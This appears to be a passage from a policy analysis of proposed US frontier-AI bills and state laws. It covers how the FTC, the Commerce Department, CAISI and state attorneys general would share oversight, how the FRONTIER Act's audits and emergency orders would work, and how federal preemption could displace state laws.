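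Senator Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would divide AI oversight among federal agencies. According to Fox Rothschild (2026), its March draft would have the FTC write rules for chatbot safeguards and enforce them with state attorneys general. The Energy Department would study loss of control and weaponization, according to the Office of Senator Blackburn's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*. An earlier version would have sent reports on catastrophic risk to the Department of Homeland Security, according to the National Law Review. All three agencies could thus have taken an interest in a developer whose chatbot talked a user through making a weapon. According to Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*, the bill was unlikely to advance as drafted, but parts of it were likely to return in narrower bills.

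The FRONTIER Act comes closest to assigning all six tasks. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside auditor and give it access to unredacted records at any time. If the auditor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could restrict the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a full one. A developer that defied the restriction could owe $10 million per violation per day, whereas a first violation of Section 5 usually carries no civil penalty.

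The bill does not list the FTC as an enforcer and might even reduce its authority. The emergency order would be the only way for any federal body to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so a developer could argue that the FTC cannot seek an injunction on that ground. The FTC could still sue over false claims or ordinary injuries. It could also compare developers' advertising with their audit reports, which they would have to publish in redacted form.

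Obernolte says the bill "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would have authorized $100 million for CAISI and had it license the auditors. Patrick Hedger of the industry group NetChoice objected that the draft's audits could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. An FTC demand for internal records carries a similar risk, but only for companies under investigation, while the audits would be routine.

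A smaller bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the center could then do what it does now "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". He thinks Congress may do nothing for a while and then act quickly after something frightening happens.

Time is short for all of these. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and members would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

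### The state laws

States have already given some of these duties to their own officials. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, in December 2025. Illinois followed with SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Anthropic was the first major developer to endorse the Illinois bill. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the three state laws with the Great American AI Act, which came out shortly after the Illinois legislature passed its bill.

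States enforce these laws, mainly through their attorneys general, who do not need the FTC's permission or its technologists. The laws could still help the FTC, because a safety framework that a developer publishes under California's law is another public claim that the agency can compare with the company's logs.

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk. It would leave their general consumer protection laws alone, so the eight states that sued OpenAI in October could probably continue their litigation. But if Congress passed the preemption without giving the new Commerce office enough staff, it would remove working state laws before a federal replacement was ready. The bill allows 180 days for the first rules, and CAISI has already spent most of that length of time without a permanent director.
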